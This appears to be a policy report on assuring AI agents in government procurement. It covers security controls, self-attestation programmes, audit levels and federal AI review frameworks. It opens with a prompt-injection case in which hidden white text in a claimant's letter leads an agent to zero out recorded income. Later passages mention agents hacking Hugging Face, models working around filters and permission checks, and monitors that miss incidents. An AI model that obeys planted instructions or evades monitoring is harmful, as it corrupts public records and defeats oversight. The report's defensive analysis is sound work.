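Suppose a benefits agency gives an AI agent its own account, with permission to read uploaded documents and correct case files. A claimant uploads a medical letter that contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to change the claimant's recorded income to zero. The agent follows the instruction, which would increase the claimant's payment.

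SP 800-53 has controls for nearly every stage of this, and the agency may have implemented all of them correctly:

| Control | What it does here | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication (IA-2, IA-9) | Confirms that the account is the agent's | None, because the credentials are valid |
| Access enforcement (AC-3) | Checks that the account may edit the file | None, because it may |
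| Malicious code protection (SI-3) | Scans the letter for malware | None, because the letter has no code in it |
| Input validation (SI-10) | Checks the letter's format and the new income figure | Usually none |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Restricts which files and fields the agent can edit | Limits the damage |
| Separation of duties (AC-5) | Can reserve approval of income changes for a caseworker | May stop the change |
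| Event logging (AU-2, AU-3, AU-12) | Records the account, time and action | Logs it |
| Log review and monitoring (AU-6, SI-4) | Looks for unusual activity | May reveal it later |
| Backup and recovery (CP-9, CP-10) | Restores the old record | Repairs the file, but not a payment already sent |

Even input validation, which should be the most promising of these, is poorly suited to catching instructions hidden in text given to a language model. NIST intended it partly to stop attackers from slipping commands into data, as when someone types database code into a box meant for a surname. Programmers can prevent that attack because the database has strict rules about what counts as a command. A language model has no such rules and takes in the caseworker's request and the claimant's letter as one stream of text. A format check won't catch an instruction written in ordinary English, nor will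 it flag an income of zero, since zero is a valid entry.

Least privilege would stop the agent from changing thousands of other people's files. It helps less with this attack, because the claimant wants a change to the file the agent is supposed to edit. The agency could remove the income field from the agent's permissions, but staff would then have to make those corrections.

Separation of duties offers the best protection, provided the caseworker compares the change with the letter and doesn't just click "approve". FedRAMP's list of required controls for a Rev5 Class B service, the old Low level, leaves out both separation of duties (AC-5) and least privilege (AC-6), as does NIST's baseline for Low systems. A benefits system would normally be rated Moderate or above and would have both, but an agency running an agent on data it had rated Low would need to add them itself.

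The log would accurately record that the agent's account changed an income field at 10:42, but a legitimate correction would produce the same entry. Unless the agency also chose to keep the agent's inputs and the steps it took, an investigator might never connect the change to the letter. Monitoring could catch an agent that altered 500 files in a minute, but a single edit during office hours would look like routine work.

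No control requires anyone to test how often this model follows instructions in material it was only meant to read, though some are broad enough to cover such a test. An agency could use penetration testing (CA-8) to have testers plant letters containing hostile instructions, or developer testing (SA-11) to demand results from the vendor. But an assessor could also mark both controls as satisfied after a conventional test of the network and software in which nobody tried to mislead the model.

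### NIST's work on controls for AI

NIST is writing guidance on applying SP 800-53 to AI, in the form of overlays that adapt the general catalogue to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists five planned overlays, for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project got its present name in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

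NIST has developed its overlays more slowly than agencies have bought AI. It published its concept paper in August 2025. By 20 October 2026, it had released only an annotated outline of one overlay, for predictive AI (systems that score or forecast), which it had circulated for discussion in January (NIST 2026). It had not released a draft overlay for AI agents, although agencies could already buy agents.

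An agent overlay could close several of the gaps in the benefits example. It might specify that agencies log what an agent read before it acted, give it edit access one case at a time, and include hostile documents in penetration tests. These controls would fit NIST's stated aim of protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Given that aim, the overlay probably would not cover an agent that misreads an honest letter or one that hides from the caseworker that it couldn't open a file.

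The overlay for developers proposed in NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) is the most relevant to declared safety levels. It would link SP 800-53 controls to NIST's draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. If NIST completes the overlay, an agency might for the first time be able to discuss a developer's misuse safeguards in terms its security officers already use. But the overlay would cover how the developer manages misuse risk, and would not necessarily confirm the developer's declared safety level.

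NIST is also working on agents' identities. Fisher (2026) argues in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) continues the series in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Better identity systems could show that an agent made a change on a particular caseworker's behalf, whereas a shared login might leave unclear which of them made it. They would not have prevented the false income entry, because nobody impersonated the agent.

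*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft from November, classifies attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce them, so that later standards can use common terms. In October, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents involving rogue agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). Neither the draft nor the practices set a requirement that a model must meet before an official authorizes it.

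### The case for keeping accreditation narrow

Many people who work on accreditation would say it should remain a security check. A shared assessment works best for facts that are the same for every customer, such as whether the provider encrypts its disks. How well a model behaves depends heavily on what it is used for, so a single government-wide verdict would mislead some agencies. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, drew a similar distinction in a December 2025 letter to its board, writing that agencies need secure AI services and the right information to assess their own uses.

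Slow approval also carries risks, since employees who can't get an approved tool may paste government data into an unapproved one. When GSA announced the priority list, its deputy administrator said that 20x had cut the process from months to a few weeks. Developers now release models every few weeks, so an assessment of each model's behaviour could finish after the model is no longer in use.

Finally, the extra work might not produce a better answer. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't yet exist, and the 20x assessors weren't sure how deeply to test even ordinary security. A cloud security firm asked to judge a model's honesty might collect the developer's system card, confirm that it was complete, and mark the requirement as met. The agency would then have the same self-reported evidence with official approval, which could be worse than having it without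 approval.

This argument is persuasive for most of a model's conduct. FedRAMP has no sensible way to certify that an agent is good at judging disability claims, and M-25-21 already requires agencies to test high-impact uses themselves. The argument is less persuasive for hostile text, because the claimant in the example is an outsider who altered a government record without permission, which is the kind of harm security accreditation is meant to prevent. Resistance to such attacks also depends partly on the model and its filters, so every agency that uses the service has an interest in the same results.

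FedRAMP could address this without setting a pass mark. It could require providers of AI agents to include their results from tests with hidden instructions in the certification package, labelled by model version and updated when the model changes. Anthropic already runs such tests for its system cards, and 20x already relies on measurements that providers regularly update, so the delay should be small. An assessor could check that the tests were run on the version in the government service without having to judge what counts as good behaviour.

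An agency can also ask for these results itself. FedRAMP tells agencies not to add security requirements for a certified provider unless they have "a demonstrable need" and notify the programme. An agency should easily be able to show that need for an AI agent that reads strangers' documents and can edit their payment records.

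## What happened when government relied on vendors' own security attestations

For cloud services, FedRAMP usually has an outside assessor examine the running system. In two other federal programmes, one for defence contractors and one for software makers, agencies relied mainly on self-attestation, a vendor's signed statement that it meets a requirement. Although neither programme was designed for AI, both put the government in roughly the position it is now in with declared safety levels, buying from suppliers that assess themselves.

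### How contractors scored themselves

Since 2016 the Defense Department has required contractors that hold its controlled unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The requirements come from SP 800-171, a standard that NIST wrote for private companies' systems. They include limiting who can log in, encrypting sensitive files and keeping logs.

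A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how much damage the gap could do. A partly met requirement usually gets no credit. A company missing two five-point items and one three-point item would score 97. The possible deductions total 313, so the lowest possible score is -203 (Pivot Point Security, 2022). The contractor then enters its score in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System.

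The department also rated how far to trust each score. Slides from its Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC, 2020) describe three kinds of assessment. Contractors do a Basic assessment themselves. In a Medium assessment, government staff read and discuss the contractor's documents. In a High assessment, they also watch the contractor's staff to see whether the controls work. The rating, called an assurance level, describes the strength of the evidence and not the result, so a contractor could report a perfect 110 based only on a Basic assessment.

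Developers' safety frameworks have no common way to indicate how thoroughly a model was tested. An official who reads that a model is below a threshold has to work out from the system card whether the finding rests on months of trials or a few days of internal tests.

### How accurate the scores were

In 2019 the department's Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. Federal News Network reported that John Ellis, an official at the Defense Contract Management Agency, later said government assessors at DIBCAC had carried out 300 assessments over several years and found only 25% of the companies compliant with all 110 requirements.

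Ellis's 75% of companies that fell short would include one that truthfully reported a score of 95, so the figure doesn't measure dishonesty. Ideal evidence would compare each company's own score with an assessor's score for the same system. Singh (2026), writing for a compliance vendor, says self-assessed scores run roughly 100 points too high across the industry. That would be a huge gap, but a vendor's estimate is weak evidence, and Ellis's figure can't confirm it.

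Some indirect evidence suggests that contractors were overconfident about their security. Among those that had been through a third-party assessment, 63% said they passed on the first attempt, according to MeriTalk. Nearly all had hired outside help to prepare. A company would rarely pay for an assessment it expected to fail, so many of the rest had probably misjudged their own security.

Some contractors also doubt their own scores. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors for the compliance company CyberSheath. The average self-reported score rose from +33 in 2025 to +51 in 2026, while the share of contractors extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%.

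One explanation is that a high score had become more valuable because the department had begun requiring a passing result for some contracts. Another is that contractors preparing for outside assessments had discovered how much they had been guessing. The survey results fit either explanation. Even the new average was 59 points short of full compliance, equivalent to missing about a dozen of the most serious controls.

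Contractors were much more confident in a second vendor's survey, from July 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors* reports that 96% of 273 contractors were confident their score would withstand review, but only 60% said they had a current score on file. At least a third were therefore confident in a score that was out of date or that they had never submitted.

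### The scheme built to check the scores

The Department of Defense (2024) explained that it had announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to move away from self-attestation. After contractors complained that the first version was too complicated and expensive, the department reduced it to three levels. Level 2 comes in two forms:

| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses |
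|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 (Self) | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor, every three years |
| 2 (C3PAO) | Defence-related controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited private firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | 110 plus 24 | DIBCAC, every three years |

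At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. Both forms of Level 2 have the same 110 requirements, so the department was paying only for stronger evidence that companies met them.

The buyer's programme manager chooses the required level based on how sensitive the contract's data is, and the contracting officer puts that level in the solicitation. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), a contractor without a passing result for that level cannot win the contract. With AI, the developer both writes the scale and assigns the level.

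The department began with self-assessments on 10 November 2025. Phase 2, due on 10 November 2026, would have brought in the private assessors. The department expected about 80,000 companies to need them.

### Why the Pentagon suspended outside assessment

The department suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the department's complaint of "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens". The department said the programme was forcing innovative companies out of defence work, and cited reports from the Small Business Administration (SBA). *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) puts the estimated cost to small businesses at over $7 billion.

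Estimates of the cost to a single company vary widely. In 2021 the department expected an assessment to cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The law firm Troutman (2026) reports an SBA estimate of up to about $593,800 for a small firm's third-party certification. The higher figure may include work that the lower ones leave out. In CyberSheath's survey, 53% of contractors called their compliance budgets "just right" and another 24% said they had more than enough. These answers seem to contradict the department, but the survey would not have included companies that had already given up on defence work.

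A shortage of assessors would have caused trouble anyway, though the department did not give it as a main reason. By December 2025 the programme had authorized 92 assessment firms, and 28 more were at earlier stages of approval. If 80,000 companies each needed an assessment every three years, each of the 92 firms would have had to complete about 290 a year. Host (2026) reports in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* that experts thought the programme needed thousands of assessors.

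GAO had warned about this in March, when it found that the department had not documented what it would do if private firms could not meet demand. Officials said they could waive the requirement, but GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such problems, then suspended the phase four months later.

The suspension removed the outside check but kept the standard, leaving an arrangement close to the one CMMC was meant to replace. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), issued under the department's new name, requires contracting officers to amend open solicitations and remove the suspended requirements from existing contracts. Contractors must still meet SP 800-171 and report cyber incidents, and programme managers can still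 ask for self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. The department also kept some government-led assessments.

A task force had 60 days to review the whole programme. It asked contractors how to reduce costs and make better use of self-attestation. It also asked, in a question published by the SBA Office of Advocacy, whether self-assessments had changed how companies manage their security or were "performed only for compliance purposes".

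More than 1,100 responses came in. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said in September that over half the respondents favoured the pause. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, Davies wanted to replace "point-in-time assessments" with something continuous and to pay more attention to contractors' factory machinery. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems.

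Continuous checks could catch a company that switches off a control a month after its assessment. But if the company runs the checks and reports the results itself, the department is still relying on self-attestation. Davies acknowledged in September that the department had not yet decided how to prove that contractors follow the rules.

The suspension has critics. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argues against loosening the standard. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, had earlier called in-person, independent audits "a fundamental necessity". The assessment firms agree, though they would earn fees from the audits. In CyberSheath's survey, 90% of contractors still wanted a legal minimum standard for cybersecurity. Many seem to object more to the cost of proving compliance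 than to the requirements.

### What software makers signed

The second programme followed the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. In September 2022, OMB told agencies in memorandum M-22-18 to use covered commercial software only if its maker attested to following NIST's practices for secure development. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a common form for these attestations in March 2024.

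A chief executive, or someone authorized to bind the company, signed the form. The signature covered four broad promises:

- to develop the software in secure environments
- to make a good-faith effort to keep its source-code supply chain trustworthy
- to keep records of where its code came from
- to use automated tools or similar processes to look for vulnerabilities

The form did not score a company's security. A company that could not make all the promises could list the gaps and submit a plan to close them, and the agency could then seek an extension from OMB. A company could also submit an outside assessment. But most companies only had to sign the form, and the government did not routinely test whether their promises were true. Agencies could ask for supporting evidence, such as a list of the software's components.

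In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued an executive order that would have required vendors to submit evidence with their attestation forms and CISA to validate a sample. President Trump removed those provisions in June, before the new system was in place.

OMB rescinded M-22-18 in January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05. OMB called the old process unproven and burdensome and said it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies can still ask vendors for the attestation form, but they now decide what assurance they need.

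"Unproven" is a fair description, because without a routine check the programme produced no figure like Ellis's 25% to show how many signed forms were accurate. It is also hard to know what the government lost by dropping the requirement. Some companies may have improved their practices before signing, but others may only have found an executive willing to sign.

### When a false statement costs money

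A vendor can face a suit under the False Claims Act if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the government or knowingly makes a false statement material to one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a vendor can't protect itself by deliberately staying ignorant. It can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A private person, often an employee, can sue on the government's behalf and receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

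The defence contractor MORSECORP reported a cybersecurity score of 104 to the government in January 2021. According to the Justice Department, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that its actual score was -142. The company did not correct the government's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena about its cybersecurity. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

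The two scores were 246 points apart on a 313-point scale. One extreme case can't support an estimate for the whole industry, but it shows why a correction matters as much as the first statement. MORSECORP might have argued that its original score was an honest mistake, but that defence became much harder after the consultant's report.

In December 2020, Georgia Tech reported a cybersecurity score of 98 for its whole campus. The Justice Department alleged that no campus-wide system existed and that the score applied to a "fictitious" environment. It also alleged that a Georgia Tech laboratory doing cyber-defence research for the military had gone years without a security plan or antivirus software on its machines. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team brought the case. Georgia Tech had disputed that the research needed such protections, and its research corporation settled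 in September 2025 for $875,000 without admitting liability.

If the allegation was right, an official could have checked every answer behind the score of 98 and still learned nothing about the laboratory's computers. An agency can make the same mistake with AI if it relies on the public model's system card but uses a government version or an integrator's product.

Suits under the Act are uncommon. Singh counts nine cybersecurity settlements in the 2025 fiscal year, worth $52 million in total, and five of them began with whistleblowers. The defence industry alone has about 200,000 companies. A contractor could reasonably expect to get away with an inflated score, unless someone on its staff knew the real one and was willing to sue.

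The investigations can also help companies that were never sued. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) draws on the office's audits and its work on cyber-fraud cases to describe common problems across contractors' networks.

### What made an attestation informative

Self-scores did give the government some information, because many contractors admitted to serious gaps when they could have claimed higher scores. The average self-score CyberSheath reported was never above zero before 2025. In 2022, a consultant who worked with aerospace and defence companies told Pivot Point Security that most of those clients had scores between -50 and +50.

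Suppliers could be candid because the rules at the time generally required them to have a score on file, but not a high one. The scale also let them report partial progress, so a buyer could learn that one supplier was at -20 and another at 90, even if neither number was exact. Vendors usually just signed the software form, so a diligent company and a careless one could submit identical forms. A vendor that admitted to a gap had to plan repairs and hope for an extension.

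The same contractor has more reason to exaggerate when a passing score decides who wins the contract. An agency that excludes any AI model above a certain safety tier likewise gives developers a reason to place their models in a lower one. Asking for the tier and the evidence without setting a cut-off removes some of that pressure, but the agency then has to judge the answers itself.

A score also meant little without records to support it. Another client in Pivot Point Security's account wanted help improving its score but, when asked, said it didn't really have a system security plan, the document that describes the system and how each control works. Without it, an assessor would have had nothing to check the score against, and the company could hardly have known whether the score was right.

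### How far the comparison applies to AI

The consultant who corrected MORSECORP's score could work from a public list of 110 requirements. Nobody can check a declared safety level that way, because each developer writes its own thresholds and judges its own results.

Public standards change too. NIST issued a new revision of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but the department still uses the previous revision and will decide when to switch. Its contractors can't reword a requirement shortly before they are assessed against it, whereas Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold shortly before publishing the Mythos 5 card.

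A fixed standard also has weaknesses. Davies complained that CMMC did not cover protecting a manufacturing line, so a contractor could have scored 110 and still had a vulnerable factory. A government checklist for AI could similarly leave out a danger that a developer would have spotted, and it would go out of date faster than SP 800-171.

Honest mistakes are also a bigger problem with AI. A contractor that wants to know whether its systems require a second login step can check the settings. A developer may test a model for weeks and still not know whether a determined group could use it to design a new weapon. The threat of a lawsuit can discourage developers from lying, but they may still be wrong about what their models can do.

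The lawsuit would also be harder to bring. A developer's statement that a model falls below a threshold is largely a judgment. A judgment can be legally false if the developer doesn't believe it or hides facts that contradict it, but that is harder to prove than a missing control. The government would also have to show that the statement affected its decision to pay, which might be difficult if the statement appeared only on the developer's website and not in the contract. A specific claim, such as a certain result on a named test of the delivered version, would be much closer to a contractor's score.

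In some ways, a buyer can learn more about an AI developer's safety than about a defence contractor's security. A defence contractor submits a number to a government database, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic publish hundreds of pages of results that outsiders can criticize. Employees at AI companies have also spoken publicly about safety problems, and an employee who knew that a developer had given the government false test results could sue under the False Claims Act.

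The arguments that stopped Phase 2 are much weaker for frontier developers. The Pentagon wanted to check about 80,000 companies, many of them small. Only a few companies supply the most capable models, and each model can serve hundreds of agencies. A bill of $593,800 might persuade a machine shop to give up defence work, but it would be a negligible expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. Small integrators are more like the machine shop, and an agency could drive them away by demanding a full outside assessment of every claims assistant. It might do better to require one only for AI agents that can change records or send payments.

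## Who can check a developer's claims

An agency that wants an outside assessment of an AI agent can use a private organization if the developer gives that organization access. Governments also test the most capable models, though a civilian contracting officer may never see the results.

### How much an assessor can see

Outside assessments differ in how much the assessor can examine and how much the assessor has to take on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a scale for this in January. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

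| Level | What the assessor examines | What the assessor takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system | Much of the information the company provides | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company says | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions again | Not yet feasible |
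| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not the company's honesty | Not yet feasible |

An AAL, like the Defense Department's ratings of contractors' self-scores, describes the evidence behind an assessment and not its result, so an assessor could work at AAL-2 and conclude that a developer's safeguards are poor.

A developer might claim that outsiders tested the same version of a model that it later sold. An AAL-1 assessor would largely have to accept this claim. An AAL-2 assessor might read internal records and interview the staff who prepared the release. An AAL-3 assessor could trace the version through all the relevant company systems, and an AAL-4 assessor could tell if someone had falsified the records.

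Most outside assessments today fall short even of AAL-1 because they rely on public information and publicly available products. Gray Swan's cheating tests probably belong in this group. Pre-release testing by METR and other evaluators comes closer to AAL-1. An official who reads in a system card that outsiders tested a model should assume the testing reached AAL-1 at best, unless the card gives reasons to think otherwise. Nobody can yet meet a solicitation that requires AAL-3.

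Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI. They also want governments to write audit requirements into procurement, with stricter ones for fields such as health and defence. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that could do the audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in creating demand for audits. But the paper's main argument is sound: developers have good reasons to keep some safety evidence confidential, and buyers can't judge that evidence without seeing it.

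The proposed audits would cover more than a declared safety level does. Besides deliberate misuse, auditors would look at information security, social effects such as addiction to AI, and unintended behaviour. Unintended behaviour includes errors that harm users or third parties, which should concern a benefits office far more than the risk of AI helping someone make weapons.

### Assessors inside the company

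Outside testers usually reach an unreleased model through a programming interface, without seeing the systems in which the developer trains, monitors and uses it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) sets out an alternative in which independent assessors would work in the developer's offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents much like an employee's.

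In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. This was much deeper access than testers normally get, but one person examining part of one system can't assess a whole company. That summer, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research also worked inside OpenAI. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have since committed to hosting embedded assessors, and Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement.

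Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, would have assessors start with the developer's own use of AI. They would check whether the developer's monitoring catches harmful acts by internal agents, whether those agents can get around their restrictions, and whether the developer's models deceive people or cheat on tasks at any stage from training onwards. Assessors would see whatever employees doing similar work can see, and the developer would have to explain any refusal of access.

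The work would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. The assessor would tell readers if a deletion affected the conclusions. A senior employee would be accountable for the response, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body.

Developers have reasons to hesitate before letting assessors into their buildings. Assessors might see trade secrets unrelated to their work, helping them takes up staff time, and they could uncover misconduct that leads to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues reply that nuclear plants, banks and meat processors already host inspectors, and that supervision, vetting and waiting periods before an assessor can join a competitor would reduce the risks. The comparison is encouraging, but those inspectors have legal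 authority, whereas a developer that volunteered for assessment could later withdraw.

An agency would benefit mostly indirectly from an assessment of Anthropic's monitoring. An assessor could confirm that Anthropic monitors its own agents well without learning anything about a claims assistant in a benefits office. However, some figures in system cards depend on this monitoring, including Anthropic's 0.01% figure for Mythos 5.1 working around filters and permission checks. If the monitoring missed half of these incidents, the true rate would be twice as high.

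### Testing a model or auditing compliance

A model test shows how a model performed under particular conditions, while a compliance audit shows whether a company followed the law or its own rules. A vendor may call either one an "independent assessment" in its sales material, so a buyer has to ask which it was.

Governments have begun to require both outside evaluations of models and outside audits of compliance. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must have qualified outsiders evaluate their models. Under Illinois's SB 315, large frontier developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The law requires them to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. An auditor might therefore confirm that the explanation exists without judging whether the tests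 were any good.

The frameworks leave outside tests largely to the developer's discretion, so a developer that decided an outside test wasn't appropriate could skip it and still pass an audit against its own framework. A developer could also fail an audit over late paperwork even though its model did well in every test.

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors verify a company's claims and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, with regulations and with the best practice in the industry. The comparison with best practice matters because a company can comply with its own framework more easily if that framework demands little. Stelling and colleagues gave such frameworks a median score of only 18%, so a buyer may learn little from a report that a company complied with its own.

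When an agency is choosing an AI agent, a test of the version on offer is more useful than a compliance audit, but the audit is better evidence of whether the developer will keep its promises about the next version.

### Who pays, who controls access and who may speak

A developer usually sets the terms on which outsiders examine it. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers grant access to non-public information through contracts that are negotiated case by case and that the public rarely sees. Developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

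An assessor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to upset it. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient assessor. They also propose a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. METR took no payment when it tested Anthropic's models, but it still needed Anthropic's permission, and testing every release of every model for free would be hard.

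FedRAMP's assessors also take fees from the companies they examine, but FedRAMP oversees them. Nobody has equivalent authority over frontier AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that oversees auditors of American listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

If developers can hold back unfavourable reports, buyers will see mostly favourable ones, even if every assessor is honest. An official who receives an assessor's report should ask whether the developer could have blocked it and whether the developer removed anything from it.

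Assessors also need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

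The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company said it objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, but talking to METR was Korbak's job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. A company can reasonably limit what its employees share even with a trusted evaluator, and an employee whose job is to work with that evaluator may not know exactly where the limit is. But the dismissals could make other employees more cautious whichever account is correct. Altman had already committed OpenAI to giving evaluators access like an employee's, and evaluators will learn less from that access if employees are afraid to answer their questions.

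Charnock and colleagues want developers and assessors to agree on access, information handling and legal protections before an assessment begins. Such terms might have prevented the dispute or made it easier to settle. Until developers publish their terms, a buyer could ask an assessor whether it chose which employees to interview and whether they could speak freely.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

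Government testers don't depend on developers' fees, and some can use secret intelligence about how attackers work. President Trump gave them a larger role on 2 June 2026 by signing *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and security.

The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations. If a model's capabilities meet a threshold, which is also classified, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates it a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials.

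Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order explicitly does not authorize a licensing or approval requirement for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to gaps this voluntary approach could leave. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets and doesn't specify who will have the resources for some of the technical work.

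Some observers doubt that developers are free to refuse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes two interventions in June 2026 that support this view. The Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides a model is a national security risk.

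TechTarget raises the same question about companies that work with federal agencies or bid for government contracts. If these companies feel obliged to take part, the government will test more of the models that agencies buy. But the June interventions show that an agency could lose access at short notice to a model it depends on.

### What the public knows about the framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework in early August and went over it with AI companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official replied that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified.

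Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but defines neither condition clearly. The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. During the review, the developer would limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of government would take part, with no single office in charge.

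At the meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. Buyers would find results from such models more relevant if they could see them.

Even the companies taking part in the framework have trouble checking its details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that the White House showed them the final text but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they are essentially relying on memory. One source described the government's definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". The final text had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. When Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October, the framework was still secret and the models it covered were still unclear.

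The White House has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. If it were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which skills most worry the NSA. These reasons apply much less to publishing who reviews a model and how long they have. The European Union publishes the criteria it uses to classify AI systems by risk (Cooley, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026). Secrecy can also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that most open-source developers didn't get to preview it.

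### The September order and accord

On 29 September, the White House announced an agreement with industry. The president signed the order on the term "super intelligence" the same day, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), but a new name gives a buyer no evidence about any model.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies also committed to oversight by their boards. The commitments are voluntary, so calling them "morally binding" doesn't help an agency enforce them.

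The vice president presented the agreement as part of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open.

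The accord gives officials a reason to ask a signatory for its audit report. They should also ask about the assurance level and who chose the auditor, because "independent audit" could describe a short test of one model or a long examination of the whole company. Perplexity, which sells to agencies through GSA, is not one of the six signatories.

### Tests by CAISI and the UK

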